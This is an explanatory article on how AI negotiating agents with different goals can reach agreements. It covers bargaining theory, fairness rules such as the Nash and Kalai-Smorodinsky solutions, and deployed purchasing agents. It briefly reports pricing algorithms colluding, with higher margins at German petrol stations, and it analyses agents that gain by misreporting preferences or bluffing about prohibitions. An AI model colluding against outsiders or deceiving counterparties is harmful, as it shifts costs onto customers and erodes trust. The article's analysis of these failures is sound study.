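# Cooperation between AI systems with different values, and whether fairness norms can be built into them

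## When AI systems with different goals need an agreement

AI systems increasingly act on behalf of particular people and organisations, and some now negotiate. Two systems that serve different interests can often both gain from an agreement, but they seldom rank the possible agreements in the same order. Researchers study how such systems can settle on one, why they sometimes fail to agree even when every party would have preferred a deal, and whether designers can make such failures rarer by building in a shared idea of fairness. This work draws on machine learning and on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

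### A supply contract

A retailer and a bicycle manufacturer each use a negotiating agent to settle next year's supply contract. Different developers built the agents, and nobody has tested them together. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) starts from a similar situation, in which companies train systems separately and deploy them without coordinating. Suppose two contracts are possible. The volume contract commits the manufacturer to a large order at a low price, and the flexible contract covers a smaller order at a higher price. If the agents don't settle on the same contract, there is no deal.

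Each firm is a *principal*, the person or organisation for whom an *agent* acts. The agent here is software that chooses offers and replies. A *utility function* gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the principal prefers. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent compares average utilities. The payoffs below come from a small game that Stastny and colleagues use. The retailer's utility comes first in each cell.

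| | Manufacturer's agent names the volume contract | Manufacturer's agent names the flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Retailer's agent names the volume contract** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Retailer's agent names the flexible contract** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The scale of a utility function is arbitrary. All of the retailer's numbers could be doubled and still describe the same preferences, so the table does not by itself show that the retailer gains four times as much as the manufacturer from the volume contract. The dispute about fairness is partly about whether the two firms' gains can be compared at all. In machine learning, utility is usually a stream of rewards over time. Stastny and colleagues score an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed) by the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, which is at least 0 and less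 than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0). Zero represents whatever the firms would do otherwise, which may still bring them something. Both contracts are worth taking only because they are better than that alternative. If another buyer offered the manufacturer a utility of 1.5, the manufacturer would do better by turning down the volume contract.

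An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. Both contracts are Pareto-optimal because switching from volume to flexible gives the manufacturer 1 more and the retailer 2 less. Having no deal is not Pareto-optimal, since either contract would be better for both firms. The set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes is the *Pareto frontier*. If the agents can also choose between the contracts by lottery, the frontier includes every such lottery. For example, flipping a fair coin gives average payoffs of (3, 1.5).

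Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, sort interactions by how far the parties' interests coincide. The range runs from pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps the others, to pure conflict, where one party's gain always goes with another's loss. Everything in between is *mixed-motive*, including most situations in life. Even in the simplest games, where two players each have two options, the players can rank the outcomes in 144 distinct ways, and the overwhelming majority of these leave some common interest.

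A *bargaining problem* is a mixed-motive situation in which several efficient agreements are all better for everyone than no deal, but the parties prefer different ones. The formal definition that Stastny and colleagues use also requires each agreement to be an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by departing alone. Both contracts meet this requirement because a firm whose agent departs from a settled contract ends up with 0.

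This makes the supply contract different from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known model of failed cooperation. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so selfish players reach an outcome that both dislike. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) describes social dilemmas in general as situations where individuals are tempted to gain at others' expense. In the supply contract, there are two ways to cooperate and each firm prefers a different one, but neither is tempted to cheat.

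### How faithful agents can fail their principals

Suppose for simplicity that each agent must name a contract once, without knowing what the other will name. Let q be the probability the retailer's agent assigns to the manufacturer's agent giving way and naming the volume contract. Naming the volume contract is worth 4q to the retailer and naming the flexible one is worth 2(1 − q), so the retailer's agent should hold out for the volume contract whenever q exceeds 1/3. For the manufacturer's agent, holding out for the flexible contract is worth 2r, where r is the chance that the retailer's agent gives way, and conceding is worth 1 − r. It should also hold out whenever r exceeds 1/3.

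Now suppose each agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will give way. Each estimates that holding out is best for its principal, so both hold out and both firms get 0. Each firm would have been better off even with the contract it liked less, which was the flexible contract for the retailer and the volume contract for the manufacturer.

Agents can still fail to agree when their estimates are correct. The game has an equilibrium in which each agent holds out with probability 2/3 and correctly judges the other's odds of doing so. The agents then name different contracts five times in nine. The retailer averages 4/3 and the manufacturer 2/3, each less than that firm would get from the contract it likes less. Real agents can talk, make counteroffers and wait, which improves their chances of agreeing considerably, but they still have an incentive to hold out.

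Aligning either agent more closely with what its principal intends would not help, because the alignment in this example is already perfect. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between a principal and its agent a "vertical" coordination problem and the relation among several principals a "horizontal" one. Most work on alignment concerns the vertical kind. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) conclude that aligning each agent with its own principal is not enough to prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

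More capable AI systems will not necessarily cooperate better. Hammond and colleagues expect agents with the same goal to coordinate better as they learn to communicate and to reason about each other. When goals differ, they think outcomes could get worse, because a principal may adopt a more capable agent to gain an advantage. They also acknowledge that AI systems could resolve disputes that people cannot, by searching through more possible settlements, monitoring compliance or acting as mediators.

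### Objectives, fairness rules and beliefs

Agents can differ in their goals, in the rule they use to judge whether a division is fair, and in their beliefs about the world. Any of these differences may cause a deal to fail, but each requires a different remedy.

Different objectives create the bargaining problem, but they don't have to prevent a solution. If both agents in the example follow the rule "choose the contract with the highest total", both name the volume contract, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. The manufacturer prefers the other contract but still gets more than it would without a deal.

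A *fairness rule* is a principle of this sort, which picks one agreement from the possible ones. Two agents may follow different rules. Suppose the retailer's developer trains its agent to maximise the total payoff, while the manufacturer's developer trains its agent to maximise the smaller of the two payoffs. Under the second rule, the flexible contract is fairer because the worse-off party gets 2 instead of 1. The agents therefore propose different contracts. Stastny and colleagues use the term *normative disagreement* for cases like this, where agents follow different fairness rules that lead to different agreements. Both rules have serious defenders, and each developer might hold its rule sincerely, but a developer might also pick whichever rule favours its client. An opponent who sees only the demands would struggle to tell which is the case.

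Two agents with the same fairness rule can still fail to agree if their beliefs differ. Suppose that the retailer will keep the profit from the bicycles and pay the manufacturer a fixed fee, and that both agents want to split the expected profit equally. The profit will be 10 if demand is strong and 2 if it is weak. The retailer's agent thinks the chance of strong demand is 25%, so it expects a profit of 4 and offers a fee of 2. The manufacturer's agent thinks the chance is 75%, so it expects a profit of 8 and asks for 4. Each may think the other is greedy. A contract that gave the manufacturer half of the actual profit would satisfy both agents, because each would expect an equal split even though they disagree about the likely total. Evidence about demand could also resolve this disagreement, but it could not resolve one about whether an agent ought to maximise the total payoff or the smaller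 of the two payoffs.

Baumann likewise treats different notions of fairness and incompatible beliefs as separate challenges for cooperation. A gap in information is easier to deal with than either, at least in principle, because one agent can reveal what it knows to the other, provided that the other has reason to believe it.

### Norms

Fairness rules determine which agreement to choose, but not what happens when someone refuses to follow them. A *norm* covers both by combining a rule for behaviour with a response to violations. Social scientists have proposed many definitions, and Stastny and colleagues find that most share these two parts. Their formal definition specifies three things for each player: the policies that comply with the norm, a test that checks the history of play for violations, and a punishment policy that takes over if there has been one.

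If the two firms negotiate a new contract every month, one possible norm requires both agents to name the volume contract every time, even if the other agent names something else. This refusal to follow punishes the deviator, which gets 0 for that month instead of 1 or 4. A second norm does the same for the flexible contract. Either norm produces a deal every month if both agents have it.

If the retailer's agent has the first norm and the manufacturer's agent has the second, each agent's ordinary conduct violates the other's norm. Both norms prescribe holding firm in response, so the firms never trade. Holding firm keeps cooperation stable among agents that share a norm, but here it sustains an *impasse*, in which a negotiation ends without a deal even though a deal would have benefited all sides.

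Stastny and colleagues define norms broadly enough to include conventions about how to divide gains and about which beliefs an agent should act on when the evidence allows several.

### The research field

Computer scientists worked on bargaining between programs long before language models existed. According to Dafoe and colleagues, researchers in the 1970s and 1980s mostly simulated groups of interacting agents. In the 1990s and early 2000s they turned to building systems that could solve distributed problems, including trading, auctions and automated negotiation. In 1997 Kraus urged the field to study agents with mixed motives as well as teams with a single goal. Competitions came later, and according to the Program on Negotiation, a university consortium, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition had a league from 2017 to 2021 in which programs negotiated with people.

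The best-known successes of machine learning came in two-player games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and poker. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees an agent a certain payoff against any opponent, so a developer can perfect the agent in isolation. In bargaining, such a strategy doesn't guarantee a good deal, because the right move depends on which of several equilibria the other agent expects, as the supply contract illustrates. Dafoe and colleagues analysed citations and found that about 10–15% of the references to multi-agent work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. These figures are rough because the classification relied on keywords.

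*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Dafoe and colleagues, proposed a field that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It named four things that cooperation requires: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and having institutions that support agreements. Much of the work on mixed motives at the time dealt with social dilemmas that had one obvious cooperative outcome. Stastny and colleagues objected in 2021 that many real situations have several, and that agents trained separately might pick different ones.

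The report by Hammond and colleagues, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in 2025, sorts failures among AI agents into three classes:

- *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. In one experiment the team fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, one on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and one on Indian rules, which send drivers to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations; the models without this training failed in 2 of 40.
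- *Conflict* is any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that falls short of the Pareto frontier. It takes in wars and lawsuits, and by this definition the lost bicycle contract as well.
- *Collusion* is cooperation that ought not to happen. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers.

The Pareto frontier reflects only the interests of the parties to an agreement, so two sellers' agents can collude on a settlement that is efficient for both sellers and bad for every customer. An agreement among AI systems is good only if it does not shift burdens onto outsiders.

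### Negotiating agents in 2026

Large firms already use such agents, mostly for routine purchasing. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that agents at Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone handle supplier deals at scale, and *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) dates Walmart's use of Pactum's platform to 2022. The agents typically negotiate with small suppliers whose contracts are worth too little to justify a human buyer's time (Human Progress, *Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table*). Their autonomy varies. At Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement (MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*). Vladimir Keil, whose company Lio sells purchasing agents, said in an October 2026 interview that no customer begins with a fully autonomous negotiator and that people at first confirm every round (鲍, *a16z对话*,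 in Chinese). It is less common for both sides to use agents. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) describes direct bargaining over payment terms between buyers' and suppliers' agents as something that may happen eventually. For private individuals, the clearest case is a trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents acting for 69 of the company's employees struck 186 deals for real belongings, worth just over $4,000 in total, without human approval of individual deals. The participants were volunteers from one office and every agent ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models, so the trial did not match the case of the retailer and the manufacturer, whose agents came from developers that had never coordinated.

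## How systems with different objectives can negotiate

The two firms in the supply example had to choose between two ready-made contracts. Most negotiations cover several issues, which lets agents with different priorities increase the total gain as well as divide it.

### Trading across issues

Suppose the retailer and the manufacturer still have to settle the delivery schedule and the payment terms. Getting its way is worth 8 points to the retailer on delivery and 2 on payment. For the manufacturer, these values are reversed. If the agents meet halfway on each issue, each firm gets 4 + 1 = 5 points. If the retailer gets its way on delivery and the manufacturer gets its way on payment, each firm gets 8.

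Each firm gains the extra 3 points only because their priorities differ. If both had valued each issue at 5, swapping would have given them 5 each, the same as meeting halfway. After the swap, there is little left to gain. The retailer could still ask for better payment terms, but the manufacturer would lose four points for every point the retailer gained.

This arithmetic assumes that the values of the separate issues can be added together. Mohammad (2025), in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, gives the example of a supplier that prefers large orders if delivery is late and small ones otherwise. Such an agent has to compare whole packages, and three issues with ten options each make 1,000 packages.

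To find a good swap, the agents must learn each other's priorities, but an agent that reveals its own can get a worse deal. Suppose the firms have agreed to choose the package that gives both the highest equal score. The retailer's agent falsely reports that delivery and payment are worth 5 points each. The retailer now appears to get only 5 points from the swap while the manufacturer gets 8, so the manufacturer has to give up about 23% of the payment issue to make the scores equal. The retailer's actual score is then 8.5, half a point higher than without the lie, and the manufacturer's is 6.2, almost two points lower.

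### Alternating offers

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a simple form of haggling. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or makes a counteroffer in the next round. They can take turns for as long as they like, but each round of delay reduces the value of a player's share to d times what it was, where d is that player's discount factor. A patient player has a d close to 1.

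Rubinstein considered only strategies that each player would still want to follow at every point in the game, including points it never expects to reach, and only one division meets this requirement. Without the requirement, almost any division could be stable. For example, if player 2 vows never to take less than 70% and player 1 believes it, player 1 can do no better than offer 70%. The requirement rules out this vow because player 2 would not always want to keep it. Suppose player 1 offers 65% and player 2 has a discount factor of 0.9. Holding out would bring player 2 70% one round later, which is worth only 63% now, so player 2 would do better to take the offer.

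Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that player 2 keeps when it proposes. Player 1 has to offer player 2 only as much as waiting would be worth, which is d2·y. So x = 1 − d2·y, and by the same reasoning y = 1 − d1·x. Combining the two equations gives

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53%, and the other player gets 47%. If player 2's discount factor is only 0.8, player 1 gets 0.2/0.28, or about 71%, and player 2 gets 29%. Player 2 should accept this, because the 36% it could get in the next round by refusing is worth only 0.8 × 36%, or 29%, today. Patience matters more than moving first in this example, because the patient player still gets 64% if the impatient one goes first. In each case the players agree immediately, since both can work out what they would get by bargaining further.

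As both players become very patient, the division approaches an equal split of the pie. In more general bargaining problems, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, the agreement with the highest product of the parties' gains (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026, *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*).

Unlike a person, who may face a deadline or interest on a debt, a software agent has no reason to be impatient unless its principal supplies one. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, point out that the patience a principal writes into its agent's instructions can therefore differ from what the principal actually loses from delay. In their negotiations between language models, the announced patience settings explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. Principals have a reason to exaggerate their patience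 if opponents will believe them. In Rubinstein's formula, where a higher discount factor means more patience, a first proposer that goes from 0.9 to 0.99 increases its share from 53% to 92% against an opponent that stays at 0.9. Liang and Xu made the settings common knowledge, but an agent outside an experiment would have to decide whether to trust what the other side claimed.

Alternating offers is still among the most common protocols for software agents with private preferences, according to Mohammad, but it has drawbacks. An agent that wastes time will probably extract more concessions, and in some evaluations over 75% of offers were repeats. Agents may also avoid exploring unusual packages, since the other side can accept any offer immediately. Mohammad describes an alternative in which an agent that starts repeating an offer must keep repeating it forever. The agents have a deal only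 when all of them have proposed and accepted the same package.

### Who should concede next

Two agents can also negotiate by making concessions at the same time. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin, who studied rules for machines with different designers, formalised this as the *monotonic concession protocol*. Both agents propose a deal in each round. After the first round, each must either repeat its last proposal or make one that the other agent prefers. They agree as soon as one agent finds the other's proposal at least as good as its own. If neither concedes in a round, the negotiation ends without a deal. The process must end if the number of possible deals is finite, because neither agent can take back a concession.

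The protocol leaves open who should give way. For that, Rosenschein and Zlotkin adopted a rule that dates back to the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen in 1930. Each agent's willingness to risk a breakdown is

Z = (utility of its own proposal − utility of the other's proposal) / utility of its own proposal

where having no deal is worth 0. The agent with the lower Z concedes, by just enough that the other agent will have the lower Z in the next round. If the two values are equal, both concede.

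*Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) sets out an argument by the economist John Harsanyi about when holding out is rational. An agent that accepts the other's proposal gets its value for certain, while one that holds out gets the value of its own proposal if the other side gives way and nothing if it refuses. Holding out is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a refusal is below a threshold, Z. An agent with a Z of 0.75 could rationally accept up to a 75% risk of breakdown.

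Suppose the retailer and the manufacturer have five possible contracts.

| Contract | Retailer's utility | Manufacturer's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| E | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Each agent opens with its favourite.

| Round | Retailer proposes | Manufacturer proposes | Retailer's Z | Manufacturer's Z | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
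| 1 | A | E | 7/9 = 0.78 | 6/8 = 0.75 | Manufacturer |
| 2 | A | D | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/7 = 0.71 | Retailer |
| 3 | B | D | 4/8 = 0.50 | 3/7 = 0.43 | Manufacturer |
| 4 | B | C | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2/6 = 0.33 | Retailer |
| 5 | C | C | | | Agreement |

In round 1, the manufacturer would lose 6 of its 8 points by accepting A, and the retailer would lose 7 of its 9 by accepting E. The manufacturer has slightly less to gain from holding out, relative to what it would lose in a breakdown, so it concedes first. The agent with the lower Z always has the proposal with the lower product of utilities, so the agents end at the contract with the highest product, which is again the Nash solution. Because Z is a ratio, doubling all of the retailer's numbers would not change the result, and the agents do not need a common scale for their principals' gains.

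The rule is weak when both agents have the same Z, as in the original supply contract. The volume contract gives the firms (4, 1) and the flexible contract gives them (2, 2). Each agent would lose half of its utility by accepting the other's proposal, so both have a Z of 0.5. Both should concede, and a coin toss then decides between the contracts. But if the retailer's agent knows that the manufacturer's agent will concede, it can refuse to concede and get 4. The manufacturer's agent has the same incentive, and if both refuse, they lose the deal.

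One solution is for the agents to randomise. In the resulting equilibrium each concedes with probability 2/3, so they fail to agree one time in nine, compared with five in nine without any haggling. Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, also describes a simpler procedure in which each agent makes one proposal, the one with the higher product of utilities wins, and a coin toss settles ties. No agent can then gain by deviating, and no deal is lost. Endriss reasonably asks why anyone would accept such a procedure. An agent that agrees to it has already accepted the product of utilities as the standard for choosing a deal.

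Both procedures also require an agent to know the other side's utilities, which it needs to make a concession or compare the values of Z. It can recognize the other side's concessions from its own preferences alone.

### What hidden information costs

Agents can gain by concealing facts about their situation even if they follow the protocol. In an example from Endriss's lecture, Ann and Bob each have letters for the same two addresses, one 2 km to the left of the post office and the other 1 km to the right. Delivering to both and returning would take each of them 6 km. Both travel less if one delivers all the letters on the left and the other delivers all the letters on the right. Going right saves 4 km and going left saves 2 km, so they toss a coin to decide who goes right, and each saves 3 km on average.

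Suppose Bob hides his letter for the address on the right and appears to have only a 4 km trip to the left. Sending him left would save him nothing, so the rule that maximises the product sends him right. He saves 4 km for certain and delivers the hidden letter while he is there, which makes the lie hard to detect.

The agents can remove this advantage by bargaining over the odds of a lottery in which the loser delivers every declared letter. If Bob hides his letter, the rule gives him a one-in-three chance of doing all the work, but when he wins, he still has to make the 2 km round trip to deliver the hidden letter. His average saving is 2.7 km, less than the 3 km he would save by declaring it. In some other cases, lotteries still leave an incentive to lie.

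Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that some losses from private information are unavoidable. They considered a buyer and a seller who bargain over one object, with neither knowing what it is worth to the other. An ideal procedure would produce a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, make honesty each party's best strategy, leave both willing to take part, and need no outside money. No procedure can do all of this if the possible values of the buyer and the seller overlap, so that neither can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile.

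The difficulty appears in a procedure designed to reward honesty, in which the retailer pays whatever cost the manufacturer reports and the manufacturer receives whatever value the retailer reports. Neither firm can change its own price by lying, so neither has a reason to lie. But if the goods are worth 60 to the retailer and cost the manufacturer 40, the retailer pays 40 and the manufacturer receives 60, so someone else has to provide the missing 20. An entry fee could cover the subsidy, but it would drive away firms with little chance of a deal.

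Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a procedure that needs no subsidy. The buyer and the seller submit sealed offers, and they trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price. In the split-the-difference version, the price is halfway between the two offers. Suppose the retailer's value and the manufacturer's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If both agents were honest, they would make every worthwhile deal. But a retailer with a value of 60 that faces an honest manufacturer gains 9 on average by bidding 60, and 12 by bidding 40. The lower bid loses some deals but gets a better price on the others.

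The manufacturer has the same incentive to exaggerate its cost. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* recounts Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution for this case, an equilibrium in which each offer is a linear function of the trader's true value:

- The retailer bids two-thirds of its value plus 8⅓.
- The manufacturer asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 25.

A retailer with a value of 60 bids about 48, and a manufacturer with a cost of 40 asks for about 52, so they don't trade, even though a price of 50 would have given each a gain of 10. In general, the firms trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. The average gain per pair is 14.1, about 84% of the 16.7 they would gain if every worthwhile deal went ahead. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the least to gain. The procedure has other equilibria, some much worse, but no voluntary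 procedure without a subsidy can beat 84% on average when values are uniformly distributed.

When the parties can keep making offers, some of the loss comes from delay. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* describes an equilibrium in which bargainers who expect large gains settle early and those who expect small gains settle later. A party can therefore show that it has little room to concede by waiting, but it loses some of the agreement's value by doing so. These losses are larger when the parties are less certain about each other's preferences.

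The theorem doesn't cover every case. If everyone knew that the seller's cost was below 40 and the buyer's value above 60, a fixed price of 50 would always work. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) found that efficient trade is often possible when both parties already own a share of the asset. A partner who might end up either buying or selling has less reason to overstate or understate its valuation. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) dropped the usual assumption that utility is the value of the object plus or minus money, and found that efficient trade can then be possible in many cases.

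Human bargainers lose more of the possible gains from trade than private information alone would force them to. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, a study of wholesale used-car sales, found that 17–24% of negotiating pairs failed to trade although both could have gained. They lost 12–23% of the available gains as a result, and the study attributes only part of that loss to the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite showed private information imposes. Better negotiators could presumably recover some of the rest.

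### Values an agent will not trade

The agents discussed so far would give way on any issue if offered enough in return. Some principals have commitments that no gain elsewhere can outweigh, such as a religious prohibition or a refusal to sell weapons. An absolute prohibition represents such a commitment correctly, because it removes any agreement that violates the commitment from consideration. A very large penalty in the utility function does not, because a sufficiently good offer would still outweigh it.

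Suppose the manufacturer has an absolute rule against night work, and contracts A, B and C all require it. Only D and E remain. If the agents still choose the contract with the highest product, they settle on D, which gives the retailer 4 instead of 6. Now suppose the retailer also has an absolute rule against paying in advance, which D and E require. Either rule alone would leave some contracts available, but together they leave none.

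Prohibitions can also destroy the gains from trading across issues. In the example with 8 and 2 points, suppose the manufacturer's agent is forbidden to concede anything on delivery, although delivery is worth only 2 points to the manufacturer. The swap that gave each firm 8 points is no longer possible. The firms can then negotiate only over payment terms, which are worth at most 2 points to the retailer.

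The agents may find a new contract that respects both rules. For example, a later delivery date might let the factory fill a large order during the day. If no such contract exists, bargaining skill won't help, and both firms are right to walk away. This differs from an impasse, where the firms fail to agree even though a deal both could accept was available.

*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* describes one option for agents whose goals cannot both be met, which is to toss a weighted coin to decide whose goal to pursue. This doesn't work if the current situation already satisfies one agent's goal, because that agent would rather let the negotiation fail than risk losing what it has. An agent with a prohibition is usually in this position. If the manufacturer doesn't run night shifts now, making no deal satisfies its rule against them, while any lottery that includes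 contract C might break it.

A claimed prohibition is hard to verify because a bluffing agent makes the same claim and refuses the same offers as an honest one. In the five-contract example, a manufacturer with no objection to night work gets 6 from contract C, but it would get 7 from contract D if it convinced the retailer that it had an absolute rule against night work.

Suppose that 20% of manufacturers really have the rule and that all the others pretend to. The claim then gives the retailer no information. The retailer can accept D and get 4, or it can make a final demand for C. A bluffing manufacturer will give in, because 6 is better than nothing, but one that really has the rule will walk away. Demanding C gets the retailer 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 on average, which is more than 4, so it should make the demand. One negotiation in five then fails even though both firms would have accepted D,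 so the bluffing hurts the manufacturers that really have the rule.

If more than a third of manufacturers had the rule, the retailer would do better to accept D. It would then honor false claims of a prohibition as well as genuine ones, so every manufacturer would have a reason to claim one.

*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) models a confrontation in which the risk of disaster rises as long as neither side concedes. Ordinary parties eventually concede, but "wild" ones never do. An ordinary party can be certain that its opponent is wild only by holding out past the point at which every ordinary opponent would have conceded, which means taking on all the risk that builds up until then.

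Evidence from outside the negotiation is easier to get. If the manufacturer has turned down profitable night work for other customers, its rule against night work is probably real, because a bluffer would have taken the money. A binding commitment made before the talks could prove that the agent won't give way, but not that the principal had a moral reason for the rule. Even a sincere principal can stretch a rule to gain an advantage. For example, a manufacturer that truly objects to night work may claim during the negotiation that night begins at six in the evening.

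## Rules for a fair division and why they give different answers

Alternating offers and Zeuthen's concession rule both lead towards the Nash solution, but an outcome isn't fair just because a procedure reliably reaches it. Economists and philosophers have proposed several other rules, which give different answers even when the parties are only dividing a sum of money.

### Four rules applied to one sum

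Two parties can divide a sum of 1 if they agree on a split, and otherwise both get nothing. The first party receives x and the second receives 1 − x. The first party's utility equals its money. The second party's utility is the square root of its money, so each extra bit matters less to it than the one before. This also makes the second party averse to risk. It values a coin toss for the whole sum the same as a guaranteed 0.25, while the first party values it at 0.5.

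Splitting the money equally gives the parties utilities of 0.5 and 0.71. Four standard rules use utilities instead of money. In the formulas, u1 and u2 are the parties' utilities from an agreement, and d1 and d2 are their utilities at the disagreement point, which are both zero here.

- The *utilitarian* rule picks the agreement with the largest total, u1 + u2. The total x + √(1 − x) is highest at x = 0.75.
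- The *egalitarian* rule gives both parties the same gain, u1 − d1 = u2 − d2, and makes that gain as large as possible. Solving x = √(1 − x) gives x = 0.618.
- The *Nash* rule picks the agreement with the largest product of gains, (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2). The product x√(1 − x) is highest at x = 0.667.
- The *Kalai-Smorodinsky* rule gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain, (u1 − d1)/(a1 − d1) = (u2 − d2)/(a2 − d2), and makes that fraction as large as possible. Here a1 and a2 are the parties' best utilities from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than no deal. Both equal 1 in this example, so the answer is again 0.618.

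*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) introduced the Nash rule, and *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) introduced the fourth rule. The utilitarian idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham. Saglam credits the egalitarian rule to the philosopher John Rawls.

In the supply contract example, the utilitarian rule selects the volume contract and the egalitarian rule selects the flexible one. Stastny and colleagues point out that the Nash rule favours a fair coin toss between the two, because the product of the average payoffs is then 4.5, compared with 4 for either contract alone.

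### Comparing one party's utility with another's

Suppose we measure the second party's utility in units half as large, so that it becomes 2√(1 − x). Its preferences haven't changed, but two of the rules now give different answers.

| Rule | First party's share | Utilities (first, second) | First party's share after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 0.500 | 0.50, 0.71 | 0.500 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.828 |
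| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.618 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.67, 0.58 | 0.667 |
| Utilitarian | 0.750 | 0.75, 0.50 | 0 |

Under the utilitarian rule, the second party now gets everything, because giving it the money adds more to total utility. Under the egalitarian rule, it gets less than before, because it needs less money to reach the same utility as the first party. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules have a property called *scale invariance*, so they give the same division as before.

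Nash wanted this property because he treated the unit of each party's utility as arbitrary. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, contrasts this with the view that utility measures what a party would pay, on a scale common to everyone. On the second view, doubling a party's utilities means the party cares twice as much, and the fair division might well change.

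Even parties that agree on how much money matters to each of them may disagree about who should get more of it. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, describes a negotiation between his small company and a partner 2,000 times its size. Together they could save $5 million on ingredients. The larger company asked for $4 million, arguing that money mattered less to it, so it needed more to gain as much. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger company, it could easily give up the $4 million. The larger company wanted both sides to gain equally, while Nalebuff's side wanted both to sacrifice equally, measured from each side's best outcome.

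In the original example, equal sacrifices also give the first party 0.618. After the second party's scale doubles, equal sacrifices give the first party 0.464 and equal gains give it 0.828. Nalebuff looked for rules that would give the same answer whether the parties compare gains or sacrifices. He rescaled each party's utility to run from 0 at no deal to 1 at its best outcome, and showed that under a weakened version of Nash's conditions, such a rule must give an answer between the Kalai-Smorodinsky and utilitarian answers on that scale. In the original example, that range runs from 0.618 to 0.75.

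The argument for the utilitarian rule is good when parties deal with each other often. If each is equally likely to be on either side of a deal, maximising the total every time gives each the most on average. The argument is much weaker for a single deal. In the doubled example, the first party gets nothing, so it has no reason to sign.

The egalitarian rule ensures that both parties benefit equally from cooperating, but it does this by giving more money to the party that benefits less from it. A party with expensive tastes, or one that pretends to have them, receives more. Both rules reward misreporting. Under the utilitarian rule, the second party gains by doubling its reported utilities. Under the egalitarian rule, it gains by halving them, which would cut the first party's share from 0.618 to 0.39.

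Some outcomes look unfair whichever rule one prefers, provided that here too the parties' utilities share a common scale. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Swapping the parties in the second outcome gives (11, 1), which is worse for both than (15, 10), so no rule that treats the parties alike would select (1, 11). But if the first party's utilities are multiplied by 11, the outcomes become (165, 10) and (11, 11), and a rule that maximises the smaller payoff selects the second.

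The utilitarian and egalitarian rules give the same answer on one scale. If we multiply the second party's original utility by 1.155, the equal-gain division and the division with the largest total are both at x = 0.667, the Nash answer. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, distinguishes comparisons of utility that aim at efficiency from those that aim at equity. At the Nash division, one scale serves both purposes. Rachmilevitch reports that, among scale-invariant rules for two parties that respond continuously to changes in the options, only the Nash rule always gives each party at least the smaller of its utilitarian and egalitarian payoffs. With three or more parties, no scale-invariant rule can guarantee this.

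The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* questions the textbook claim that scale-invariant rules involve no comparison between people. The Nash rule does compare proportional changes. It favors a change that reduces one party's gain by 2% if it increases the other's by 3%.

### Options that nobody chooses

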